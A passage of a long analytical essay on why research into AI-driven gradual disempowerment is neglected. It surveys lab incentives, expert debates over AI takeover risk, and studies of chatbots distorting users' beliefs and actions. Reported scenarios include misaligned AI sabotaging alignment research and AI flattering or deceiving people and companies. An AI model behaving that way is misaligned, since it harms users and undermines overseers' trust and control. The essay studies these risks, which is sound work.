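Companies come closest to matching the universities on hallucinations and coding errors, where better results also improve the product. They are furthest behind on misinformation and medicine. This fits the idea that companies prefer research that improves their products, although they may also leave medicine to people who work with hospitals. Keyword counts are a crude measure, and several of these counts are very small.

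The overall difference is small, 4 per cent against 6. If companies' fear for their products were the main cause of the gaps, universities should have filled far more of them. Strauss and colleagues offer two further reasons for the gaps. Academics cannot see the logs that show how people use AI, and the belief that danger lies in the model itself has spread from people worried about existential risk into companies and then universities. Both would also hold back work on structural risk.

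Strauss and colleagues looked for research gaps, but none of their categories specifically covers whether people keep influence over institutions. Their data also end two months after *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, too early to include follow-up research.

### Findings a company might regret

The evidence that companies avoid awkward findings is partly inference. Strauss and colleagues argue that detailed logs can reveal bias or manipulation, which a company would not want to publicize and which could help someone suing it. Delaney and colleagues make a similar point about building small misaligned models to study them. A company that can be shown to have known how its product might fail is more likely to lose a negligence case when the product does fail.

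The most specific allegations concern OpenAI. In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders relays a spring 2026 report by the journalist Jasmine Sun in The New York Times. Anonymous sources told Sun that Chris Lehane, a lobbyist who joined OpenAI in 2024, had killed or sidelined several studies. The studies concerned AI's environmental impact, differences in use by gender and between urban and rural areas, ChatGPT's influence on career decisions, and the long-run economy. Lehane told Sun that the company wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". The anonymous sources said the rule was to release nothing about a problem until OpenAI had a solution.

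Such a rule would exclude gradual disempowerment almost automatically, because, as Kulveit and colleagues emphasise in the plain-language summary of their conference paper, no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. A company could adopt the rule in good faith. Saunders thinks policymakers are more welcoming to a company with a tidy proposal than to one with an ambiguous finding, and accepts that forecasting the long-run effects of such a young technology may be premature. However, all this rests on anonymous sources at one company, and Lehane described the choice as a preference about method.

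Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he was leaving because he wanted more freedom to publish, more independence, and more time for issues that cut across the whole industry. Structural risks are such issues, and an employee of one company is badly placed to study the others. Brundage still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

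Anthropic's record is some evidence against the theory. It has published unflattering results, including *Who's in Charge?*, on distorted judgment in conversations with its chatbot Claude. In another study, junior engineers who used its coding tool were not much faster at finishing tasks and understood the work less well. Saunders regards this openness as partly a branding strategy, but it still makes the findings public.

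Fear of embarrassment should also matter less for research on structural risk than for these studies, because evidence that automated governments neglect their citizens would not implicate one company's chatbot in particular. If nobody can say who is to blame, a company has little reason to study the problem. It also has little reason to suppress the findings, unless it expects them to lead to taxes or limits on the whole industry.

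### Problems a researcher can finish

Academics usually have no product to protect, but they need results. The sociologist Joan Fujimura spent years interviewing and observing cancer researchers in the 1980s to find out why so many had turned to molecular biology. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* describes how scientists look for "doable" problems, those for which they can line up the money, staff, materials, methods and audience and still publish soon enough to keep their careers going. A tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders would turn down anyone who warned them not to expect progress within five years.

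Cancer research changed when molecular biologists offered their colleagues a theory along with standard techniques for testing it. The theory was that cancer comes from normal genes that somehow turn harmful, and the techniques were for copying and altering DNA. Other laboratories could adopt both without inventing a method. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 projects on these genes in 1983 and 648 in 1987, while its spending on them rose from $5.5 million to $103.2 million. According to Fujimura, by 1984 people were taking up this research mainly because others already had.

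Some technical AI safety research also comes with ready-made methods. Delaney and colleagues note that academics can study the internal workings of models without access to the largest ones, and that the results lend themselves to papers. A doctoral student can take a free model, apply a published technique and have something to submit fairly soon. Each project on Raymond Douglas's list for gradual disempowerment needs its own design, and someone who wanted to study forty public offices might spend a year just negotiating access. A capable researcher could devise a method for such a project, but there isn't yet one that the next researcher can reuse.

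Fujimura's account fits laboratory science better than history or political science, where scholars often spend years on a book. A historian of the British aristocracy needs archives more than expensive equipment, so the pressure for quick results can't explain why historians have neglected the subject.

Concern for their reputation may deter some academics from this work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI that improves itself. One doctoral student said that anyone raising such ideas in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another participant, who worked for a frontier laboratory rather than a university, thought academics could lose funding over it. Researchers at the laboratories said that their leaders encouraged these conversations.

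The interviews give some reason to doubt that people at companies cannot speak freely. Laboratory staff may be able to discuss a far-fetched scenario over lunch even if they cannot publish on it, and academics who are free to publish may worry about looking silly. However, only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews were not about structural risk.

The companies' choices also affect universities. Strauss and colleagues counted an average of 78 citations per company paper on generative AI and 22 per university paper. Citations help academics get jobs and grants, so a young researcher has some reason to work on whatever the laboratories are discussing.

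### Undone science

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that campaigners and civil society groups think could benefit many people but that stays unfunded, incomplete or ignored. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) argue that science tends to follow the interests of privileged groups because research is expensive and elites set the agenda for public and private funders. They stress that this is only a tendency, since funders differ, elites disagree and some projects need little money. Researchers who do such research anyway may lose standing with their colleagues.

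One of their cases closely resembles the position of structural risk. American and Canadian regulators restricted a chlorine-based chemical only when detailed evidence showed that the particular substance was harmful. Greenpeace and an official advisory body for the Great Lakes wanted them to treat the whole class as dangerous until industry showed otherwise. There were tens of thousands of these substances, perhaps hundreds of thousands counting by-products and breakdown products. Nobody could test them all, so the critics argued that the research the rules seemed to require could not be done. An industry spokesman replied that judging anything other than individual products would be "non-science".

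AI developers also test one system at a time, and every model in the imaginary tax service could pass those tests. But when people complained about chlorine, scientists had already documented that some of the chemicals harmed wildlife and threatened people, whereas the worst harm from gradual disempowerment has yet to happen.

Calling research "undone science" doesn't show that it is worth doing. Frickel and colleagues recognise that campaigners may think researchers ought to fill a gap that the researchers consider not worth pursuing. Most of their cases come from environmental health, and they leave open how far the idea applies elsewhere.

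### A track for arguments

*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in the International Conference on Machine Learning's separate track for position papers, which need not report a new result. Kulveit and colleagues could therefore publish on a subject with no dataset or benchmark at a conference that hiring committees in computer science respect.

The position paper track does less for researchers who follow up on a published argument. A second paper making the same argument would have little to add, and a paper testing it would no longer be a position paper. It would have to compete in the main track against papers on new algorithms, or go to a social science journal whose reviewers might not know the argument. A computer scientist can therefore get credit more easily for warning of a risk than for checking whether the warning is justified, though nobody seems to have measured how often this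 discourages researchers.

### What the laboratories now publish

Anthropic has gone furthest towards studying these questions inside a laboratory. In March 2026 it launched the Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank on how AI affects society, the economy and security. Its staff of about 30 came from three existing teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, so the launch was partly a reorganisation. One of those teams works largely on threats such as cyberattacks.

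The research agenda that Anthropic (2026) published for the institute in May never mentions gradual disempowerment, but several of its questions come close.

| Part of the disempowerment argument | Nearest question in the agenda | What the question leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People lose economic influence | How does concentrated use of AI among firms affect labour's share of income? | Very little |
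| Workers lose their leverage | Can workers keep or transform their power? | Whether governments, like employers, stop needing them |
| Culture drifts away from human interests | What happens to beliefs when many people consult the same few models? | Whether AI systems spread ideas that are worse for people |
| States stop needing their citizens | Does AI make surveillance cheaper or more effective? | Whether a government that no longer needs people still serves them |
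| Losses in one system cause losses in another | No direct counterpart | The feedback itself |

The difference is clearest on paid work. The agenda includes the question of how people might find other sources of meaning if work became much less central to their lives. Someone worried about disempowerment would also ask what those people could still withhold from an employer or a government that ignored them.

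Anthropic's economic forecasts stop at the same point. *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models American jobs, growth, wages and unemployment in 2030. In the scenarios with the fastest growth, knowledge workers suffer while society becomes far richer, and Anthropic concludes that the challenge is then to share the gains. The model cannot show whether people would still have enough political power to insist on a share. Anton Korinek, the lead author of the technical report behind the model, raised a version of this question in the earlier paper with Joseph Stiglitz.

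Other teams at Anthropic have studied how individuals use AI and how AI systems affect one another. *Societal Impacts* describes a survey of nearly 81,000 users and efforts to help outside researchers study how people use Claude. The company has also published examples of unexpected failures that the tendencies of current models can produce when many models interact. This work begins to fill the gap that Delaney and colleagues found in 2024.

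The societal impacts team uses its findings to improve Anthropic's models and products, which probably helps explain why research on individuals has come first. If Claude gives someone bad advice, Anthropic can change Claude, but it has no comparable remedy for a ministry that no longer needs taxpayers. But Anthropic also supports work with no obvious product to improve. When it launched the institute, it appointed Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, to lead work on AI and the rule of law. A study of how automated governments treat their citizens would fit well in that work.

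OpenAI relies more on outside economists. Its *Economic Research Exchange* supports independent researchers who study AI's effects on workers, firms, institutions and the wider economy. Applicants must explain how OpenAI's tools would help answer their question, which is easier for someone studying an office that uses ChatGPT than for someone studying why a parliament listens to voters.

OpenAI also published a policy paper in April 2026 on the economic effects of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that the paper presented its ideas as a starting point for discussion and that critics called them a cover for avoiding regulation. The Deep View's *Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal* says about three dozen of the company's researchers contributed, so its staff do get time to think about society as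 a whole.

Saunders's proposals include a public wealth fund and a shift in taxation from payrolls towards capital gains. Both might protect household incomes, but if the argument from rentier states is right, the tax shift would also remove one reason for a government to listen to its citizens. An economist could look for early signs of this in places that have already moved much of their taxation away from wages.

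## The view that the neglect is reasonable

A researcher with secure funding and no product to protect might still decline to study gradual disempowerment because they think other work would do more good. Several people who know the argument well have decided this. They tend to accept that AI will make institutions less dependent on people, but they doubt that this is the greatest danger from AI or that anyone can do much about it yet.

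### The value of one more researcher

Effective altruists usually compare problems by multiplying three factors. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability, another word for tractability, is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling their effort. Neglectedness is how much one more person adds to the existing effort, in percentage terms. *Against neglectedness*, an essay that criticises the weight the framework gives to the last factor, sets the three out as fractions:

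$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{increase in effort}} \times \frac{\text{increase in effort}}{\text{extra person}}$$

Suppose two problems would be equally valuable to solve, and a thousand people work on the first while ten work on the second. A newcomer would add 0.1 per cent to the effort on the first or 10 per cent to the effort on the second. If doubling the effort on either problem would solve a tenth of it, the newcomer does a hundred times as much good by working on the neglected one.

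| Invented problem | People working on it | Share a doubling would solve | Good done by one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Neglected, equally tractable | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Neglected, barely tractable | 10 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Neglected, hopeless | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The neglected problem loses its whole advantage if doubling the resources spent on it would solve only 0.1 per cent of it. If doubling them would solve none of it, no amount of neglect makes the problem worth choosing. Neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for staying away. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes try to prevent its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is extremely hard.

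But calling a problem nearly hopeless is a strong claim. Kwa (2023), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, starts from the common assumption that each doubling of effort solves about the same share of a problem. If that share were 0.1 per cent, ten people could double their number thirty times, until they outnumbered everyone alive, and still solve only 3 per cent of the problem. Few problems are that hard, though Kwa allows exceptions, including problems that nobody has a feasible plan for attacking.

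Gradual disempowerment may be such an exception, since even Kulveit and colleagues know of no such plan. But few people have looked for one, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Under the framework, exploring a new problem also has some value, because the problem might turn out to be easier than anyone thought.

### Help from aligned AI

Tom Davidson, a co-founder of Forethought, argues that people should perhaps leave the problem to better AI. He makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. He asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies could lose their power if developers had learned to make AI do what people want. He suggests that each of them could ask a truthful and extremely capable AI adviser where things were heading. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly,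 and AI could help them reach a bargain.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay half aligned for long. The most distinctive version of gradual disempowerment requires systems that do not try to seize power but do not quite serve people either. The process would take years, during which companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. Fairly well-aligned systems would make their successors better aligned. Badly aligned ones might sabotage the work, but then the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Davidson admits that this reasoning leaves a gap for systems that care only about getting a good score, which might neither sabotage the research nor really help with it.

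Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would give everyone the kind of adviser that Davidson imagines for presidents. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, ranks possible remedies in a post that took about an hour and a half to write. The top three are:

- A law or norm that makes AI companies let outside firms retrain their models. Those firms would then compete over how faithfully their versions serve the user. The AI companies could still make about as much money, though someone would have to stop customers from building biological weapons.
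- An AI representative for every person, which would invest their money, pursue their interests and warn them if, say, a company was slipping out of its shareholders' control.
- Greater public awareness, so that people negotiate while they still have power.

Greenblatt expects little from efforts to spread AI through the economy or to make teams of people and AI more productive, because businesses already have huge incentives to do both and success might only speed up the transition. He also gives low priority to developing a theory of how to align a whole civilisation, because it is hard and aligned AI could work on it later. The post does not recommend that anyone drop other work for its top three proposals. Greenblatt concentrates on misalignment, which seems to him much more likely to disempower everybody.

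Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replied that if individuals get AI representatives, corporations and states will get them too, and can pay for stronger ones. Someone who sues a large company today probably faces better lawyers, but a clever plaintiff may outwit them because they are human, whereas a cheap model would probably lose to an expensive one. A company's systems can also share information and follow a single plan, while each citizen's system serves a different client. Kulveit still wants people to have representatives, but thinks they will also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

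A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked what a representative could do for a manual worker whom robots outperform. The worker would have nothing left to bargain with, so the representative might describe the situation accurately but have no action to suggest. Greenblatt would answer that people should get representatives before that point. The commenter thought this would not help much, because weaker AI gives the biggest advantage to whoever already has skilled staff and money.

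David Duvenaud's case that aligned AI is not enough, even if every system does exactly what its operator wants, depends more on competition between states. He told Wiblin that governments can tolerate road blockades and civil disobedience today because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing to do but campaign, a government that allowed as much protest as now might collapse. A government that restricted people's movements would no longer lose their work by doing so. Voters could elect a party that promised to keep humans in charge, but Duvenaud expects competition to make the promise impossible to keep.

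Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In the comments on Davidson's notes, Kulveit agreed that AI that carried out humanity's considered wishes would solve the problem, but denied that AI that merely did what its developer wanted and handled conflicts without egregious errors would. Davidson replied that if AI met even this modest standard about as well as a fairly competent person, he would be far less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. So they also disagree about what will happen, mainly about how hard states and companies will compete and how easily their leaders can agree to stop.

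### Leaving it until later

Even someone who expects gradual disempowerment to cause harm might reasonably put off working on it. By the time people notice an AI takeover or a coup, it may be too late to resist. Davidson argues that a slower process would give them time to understand it, and better tools for dealing with it than anyone has now. In the most extreme case, where every human stood to lose, everyone would have a reason to help.

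Forethought's staff have disagreed about this. When the institute announced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, a reader asked whether it would develop plans to avoid gradual disempowerment. A team member replied that the subject was definitely in scope and that two colleagues, including Davidson, were pretty worried about it, but was less convinced of the value of working on it. The team member thought that people would probably foresee and prevent the bad scenarios, especially with help from advanced AI, and that the likelier scenarios seemed more "alien" than bad. The team member also thought it looked particularly hard to steer history away from any outcomes that really were bad.

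The reader answered that many people were already failing to see the problem coming, including an AI safety community that had been too optimistic about companies putting safety ahead of competition. The reader argued that foresight would also not be enough, because the danger comes from collective action problems, and considered it a fallacy to assume that other people will address a problem if it is real. In the reader's summary, one side thought the problem would not stay neglected and was not tractable, while the other thought it was neglected now, might need a lot of work to become tractable, and was important enough to deserve that work.

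The sceptical position is more coherent than it sounds in this summary, because later generations may deal with the easy part of the problem and leave a remainder that is too hard for anyone. Counting on other people can also be reasonable. For example, almost nobody needs to volunteer to make AI better at writing software, since companies will pay for that. 80,000 Hours tells its readers to consider how much effort a problem will attract in future, although it has no general method for estimating this.

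People may no longer be able to act by the time they want to. Duvenaud argues that societies need better ways of forecasting, governing and coordinating before people lose their practical power. On his account, people would be most motivated to act when they were least able to. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author added in the discussion of Davidson's notes that some leaders might not want to act. They might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over their domain afterwards, and each one who accepted would put pressure on the rest to do the same. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there is no obviously correct way to do so.

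Davidson could reply that a hundred years is plenty of time to reconsider. That depends on how soon the loss becomes irreversible, and nobody has a good estimate.

### Owners of capital

If machines do all the work, people will earn no wages, but Davidson expects the income to go to the machines' human owners, whose AI systems would invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could produce more computing capacity so quickly that competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving the systems with nothing to save. Governments could tax any surplus at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

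How quickly AI systems could overtake people in wealth depends heavily on how much they can save. Suppose that people own 99 per cent of all capital and AI systems own 1 per cent. Both earn 20 per cent a year, but people spend two percentage points of that while the AI systems reinvest everything. After a century people still own about 95 per cent, and after three centuries about 39 per cent. If the AI systems cannot save at all, they never catch up. On these invented figures Davidson's objection holds for a long time, so the main threat to owners would have to come from something other than AI systems saving more than people do.

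Duvenaud answers that owning something does not guarantee control of it. The English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution had land and political connections, and could see what the new manufacturers were doing, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once held absolute power and became figureheads. Kulveit cites Britain's tax authority, which descends from medieval customs collectors and still acts in the monarch's name, though the monarch now has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money.

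One commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. That sounds more like a violent AI takeover followed by prudent surrenders. This is a good objection to the analogy with kings, but a weaker one to the analogy with aristocrats. Duvenaud himself told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small rent forever, only that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

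Owners are vulnerable largely because they rely on the state to enforce their property rights. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, since owners already depend on the state completely. Another commenter pointed out that people who lose their savings can usually go back to work, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. If no one earned wages, everyone would be in the pensioners' position.

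Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would decide what sells. People exploited by AI entertainment would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit replied that culture also shapes demand. He cited anonymous social media accounts whose owners have very little money but influence the opinions of a man more than ten million times as rich. Davidson found the example less worrying because the man remained exceptionally productive and because people would own the AI systems that produced the culture.

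The argument from ownership applies only to owners. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence while a small group kept theirs, and that this could happen without a plot if an elite let competition and cultural change run their course. He classes the result as power concentration, a label that funders also prefer. The classification makes little difference to someone with no shares, and researchers would need to understand the same mechanism whatever they called it.

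### When a handover would be good

Some critics question whether losing control to AI would be bad. Davidson writes that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better on every count. He compares human leaders in such a world to a ten-year-old making big decisions. Refusing to hand over control might then be a grave mistake.

Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that a large body of research since the psychologist Paul Meehl's work of 1954 has found that statistical prediction can outperform human judgment in some domains. Collins has often argued for giving more decisions to machines, but worries that competition could continue the process until no people are involved. A hospital that lets software read its scans can compare the results with what happened to the patients, but a country that lets software choose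 its long-term goals has no comparable check.

Kulveit asked in reply whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up rubber-stamping decisions that no human really makes. If the systems serve the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship. Davidson did not see why officials would let the first outcome happen, since they could presumably notice it and change the systems' goals.

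Wiblin put a more philosophical version of the objection to Duvenaud. If some things are valuable whatever people think of them, or if AI systems have experiences that matter morally, a future run by machines might be good even though no human chose it. Duvenaud answered that people who keep control can still choose such a future if they come to want it. No experiment could settle whether a world of competing machines is valuable in itself, but his estimate of the risk depends heavily on the answer. He put the chance that nearly everything he values will be gone by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, and said it would probably be only 5 or 10 per cent if he thought such a world was valuable in itself.

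### How likely it is

Davidson's most quoted guess is that total disempowerment is "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The guess applies only to scenarios in which every human loses power even though developers have solved alignment. It does not cover cases where AI is slightly misaligned, which Davidson considers the most interesting version, or cases where most but not all people lose out.

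Davidson also tried to argue the other side. His story has about twenty leading AI companies and several blocs of states. People come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the world, partly because the belief excuses what they are already doing to get ahead. They prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling the truthful kind and eventually deceive even themselves. The few people who still want the truth control under 1 per cent of the wealth. States cannot make a deal because no state's AI can verify another's without seeing secrets. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still did not think it a large threat. He reasoned that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this honesty might well carry over to what they cannot check.

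Even if the guess is right, it does not follow that researchers should work on something else. Suppose gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as a takeover by misaligned AI and equally bad, and 20 people work on it compared with 500 on takeover. If the two problems are equally tractable, one more person would do two and a half times as much good working on gradual disempowerment. To favour work on takeover, a sceptic who accepted those headcounts would have to believe that disempowerment was at least two and a half times harder to make progress on. Many people believe this, including Duvenaud.

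The calculation treats the two dangers as separate, but they may be linked. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one where people go some way towards gradual disempowerment and then get alignment wrong. One of his co-authors expects safe AI to perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competitors will not use it, even if researchers know how to build it. Another participant in the discussion suggested that people might survive even fairly serious misalignment as long as the economy still needed them. If these links are real, work on either danger should help with the other, and a ratio of probabilities is less useful for deciding where to put an extra researcher.

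### Three years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the most prominent recent argument for working on takeover first. In the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (reproduced in Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military.

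Christiano said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the odds would be something like a coin flip. He hoped for much better, but considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He stressed that he had no quantitative model and that any number was a subjective opinion. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three.

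He expects trouble so soon because AI may start to speed up AI research. Infobae reports one of his examples, a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. A year earlier AI systems had done fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably, and by the time of the lectures they managed around 40 per cent. He also thought that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he then asked in the second lecture what would follow if the same thing happened in machine learning.

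If AI might seize power in three years, a loss of influence that takes forty matters less. That is a better reason to study takeover first than to neglect the slower problem, since research on takeover loses most of its value if it arrives late, while research on gradual disempowerment may be able to wait. A 15 per cent chance of catastrophe still leaves an 85 per cent chance that the slower problem arises, so it reduces the expected value of preparing for that problem by only about a seventh, and a 50 per cent chance would reduce it by half.

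The question is again whether people will keep enough power to act later. Rapid progress makes that less likely, since it would also shorten the gradual loss of power. The essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, which argues that states and companies will stop caring about people they do not need, accepts that dangerous AI is an important threat. In a reply to Greenblatt, one co-author still defended work that keeps the interests of the powerful tied to those of ordinary people. He argued that this tie has done a lot of good over the last two centuries, and that one can protect it without being able to describe each step towards disaster.

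Christiano's warning also gives researchers a reason to study structural risk in the wider sense. He wants shared safety standards, international coordination and probably a slowdown now, all of which require rivals to hold back together. According to BetaKit, he says that people, companies and countries face risks if they hold back from using AI while others go ahead. Someone who took the three-year warning seriously could reasonably put off a study of the British aristocracy, but would have good reason to study how competing laboratories might verify a pause. Christiano has also written about slower dangers. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which Collins lists as a precursor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes humanity going "out with a whimper" as human reasoning stops being able to compete.

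### Premises that research could test

Whether a future without human control could be good is a question of values, and so is whether a comfortable loss of influence counts as a catastrophe. Most of the other premises are empirical, though some are hard to test because they concern a world that does not exist yet.

Greenblatt's favourite remedy depends on how well a weak AI representative does against a strong one. Researchers could have cheap and expensive models negotiate the same contracts and record how much each client gets. If the cheaper model's clients did almost as well, Kulveit's main objection would be much weaker. Davidson's hope for truthful advisers depends on whether people keep listening to advice they dislike. A company could offer customers a blunt assistant and a flattering one, and see which they still used after six months. On ownership, economic historians could check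 whether families that managed their own estates kept more of their income over several generations than absentee owners who left everything to agents.

Each result would change the calculation sceptics use to justify working on something else. Kulveit's group in Prague had started on the negotiation experiments, in which AI systems bargained and looked for compromises. By June 2025 it had cut them back almost to nothing because it could not find the money for the large amount of engineering and computing they needed.

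## What researchers found when they tried

Explanations for the shortage of studies differ on whether anyone could do such a study now. If researchers lack a method, those who try should get stuck on definitions or measure something else, but if the obstacle is money, careers or priorities, they should get usable results once they start. Several groups tried in 2026 and got usable results but also ran into problems with definitions and measurement, sometimes in the same paper.

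### 1.5 million conversations

The largest attempt is *Who's in Charge?*, which two Anthropic researchers published in January 2026 with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. They studied how often conversations with the chatbot Claude put people at risk of situational disempowerment, meaning that people form inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their values.

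Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might instead pressure them to rank economic needs above a forest they care about. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express their views, which they send anyway because they are short of time. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but owns a GPS device has lost nothing on this definition.

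A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The potential is always there, and whether it does any harm depends on how the doctor behaves.

The researchers used Claude to rate so many conversations without reading people's private messages. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding help, and those in which the user meant harm. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three covered the potential to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four covered conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment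 to it, dependence on it, and the user being in a vulnerable state. On the scale for beliefs, leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected is mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe.

The researchers checked these ratings against human ones, and more than 95 per cent fell within one level. That is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would also be within one level of everything except "severe". The first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations that mattered.

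The main sample covered 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe ratings for value judgments and actions were rarer, though still above one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved someone in a severely vulnerable state. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

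The potential for disempowerment varied widely by subject. Counting both moderate and severe ratings, it was present in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture, and under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up some 40 per cent of all use.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had gone on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, the user had done something inconsistent with their values, typically sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Some said, "It wasn't me." Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

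The researchers couldn't measure a trend from one week of conversations in December, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. So they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

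The reason for the increase is unclear. Conversations on risky subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released new models at about the same time, but the increase was gradual over months, with no jump at the release. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The increase may also come partly from a change in who leaves ratings. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people click thumbs down over broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

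Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with the potential to disempower them. They were much less pleased when their later messages showed that their judgment or actions had been distorted, often with regret. A company that trained its model on immediate reactions could therefore make the problem worse. To test this, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's decision, generated 32 answers to each, and chose among them with a preference model, which scores answers during training. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed how often they were disempowering, so on these prompts the usual training signal had little effect on the problem either way.

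### From a person to a ministry

The researchers chose an individual-level measure because it is "tractable to investigate", and privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. The choice was worthwhile because it gave them quantitative results that could have turned out differently, which few other writers on the subject have produced.

But we can learn very little about institutions from those numbers. *Who's in Charge?* itself acknowledges that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A tax inspector who loses the job to software, understands why, and writes a sincere letter of protest that nobody has to answer would count as fully empowered on this measure. So a rate of zero would not refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument, nor would a rate of 10 per cent establish it.

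Researchers could still use the same tools to study an institution. The study mentions an analysis suggesting that British members of parliament use chatbots to write speeches. If a ministry shared its staff's chatbot conversations, the classifiers could estimate how often officials ask what to decide, rather than how to carry out a decision they have made, and how often they change the draft they get back. Yearly figures from a dozen ministries would be evidence about where decisions come from. To learn whether the ministries had also become less responsive to the public, researchers would have to match the conversations with outcomes, such as how many appeals succeeded. The study's researchers list interviews, following users over many conversations, randomised trials and work on more structural forms of disempowerment among their next steps.

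### Five votes on a committee

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts with the group instead of the individual. Moon and Boudreaux, who work at the American policy research institute RAND, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. The central idea is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a choice if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power.

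Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. AI can reduce human control by removing people from decisions, gaining a say in those decisions, or setting the options people choose from.

Suppose a town committee of five people decides by majority vote what to build on an empty site. Any three members can decide the vote, so there are ten minimal winning coalitions. The town could then bring in AI by abolishing two seats because software now does their work, by giving two AI systems votes alongside the five people, or by leaving the votes alone and having an AI system draw up the shortlist.

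| Invented committee | Who votes | Size of a minimal coalition | Minimal coalitions | Made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| People removed | 3 people | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| AI admitted | 5 people, 2 AI systems | 4 | 35 | 5 |
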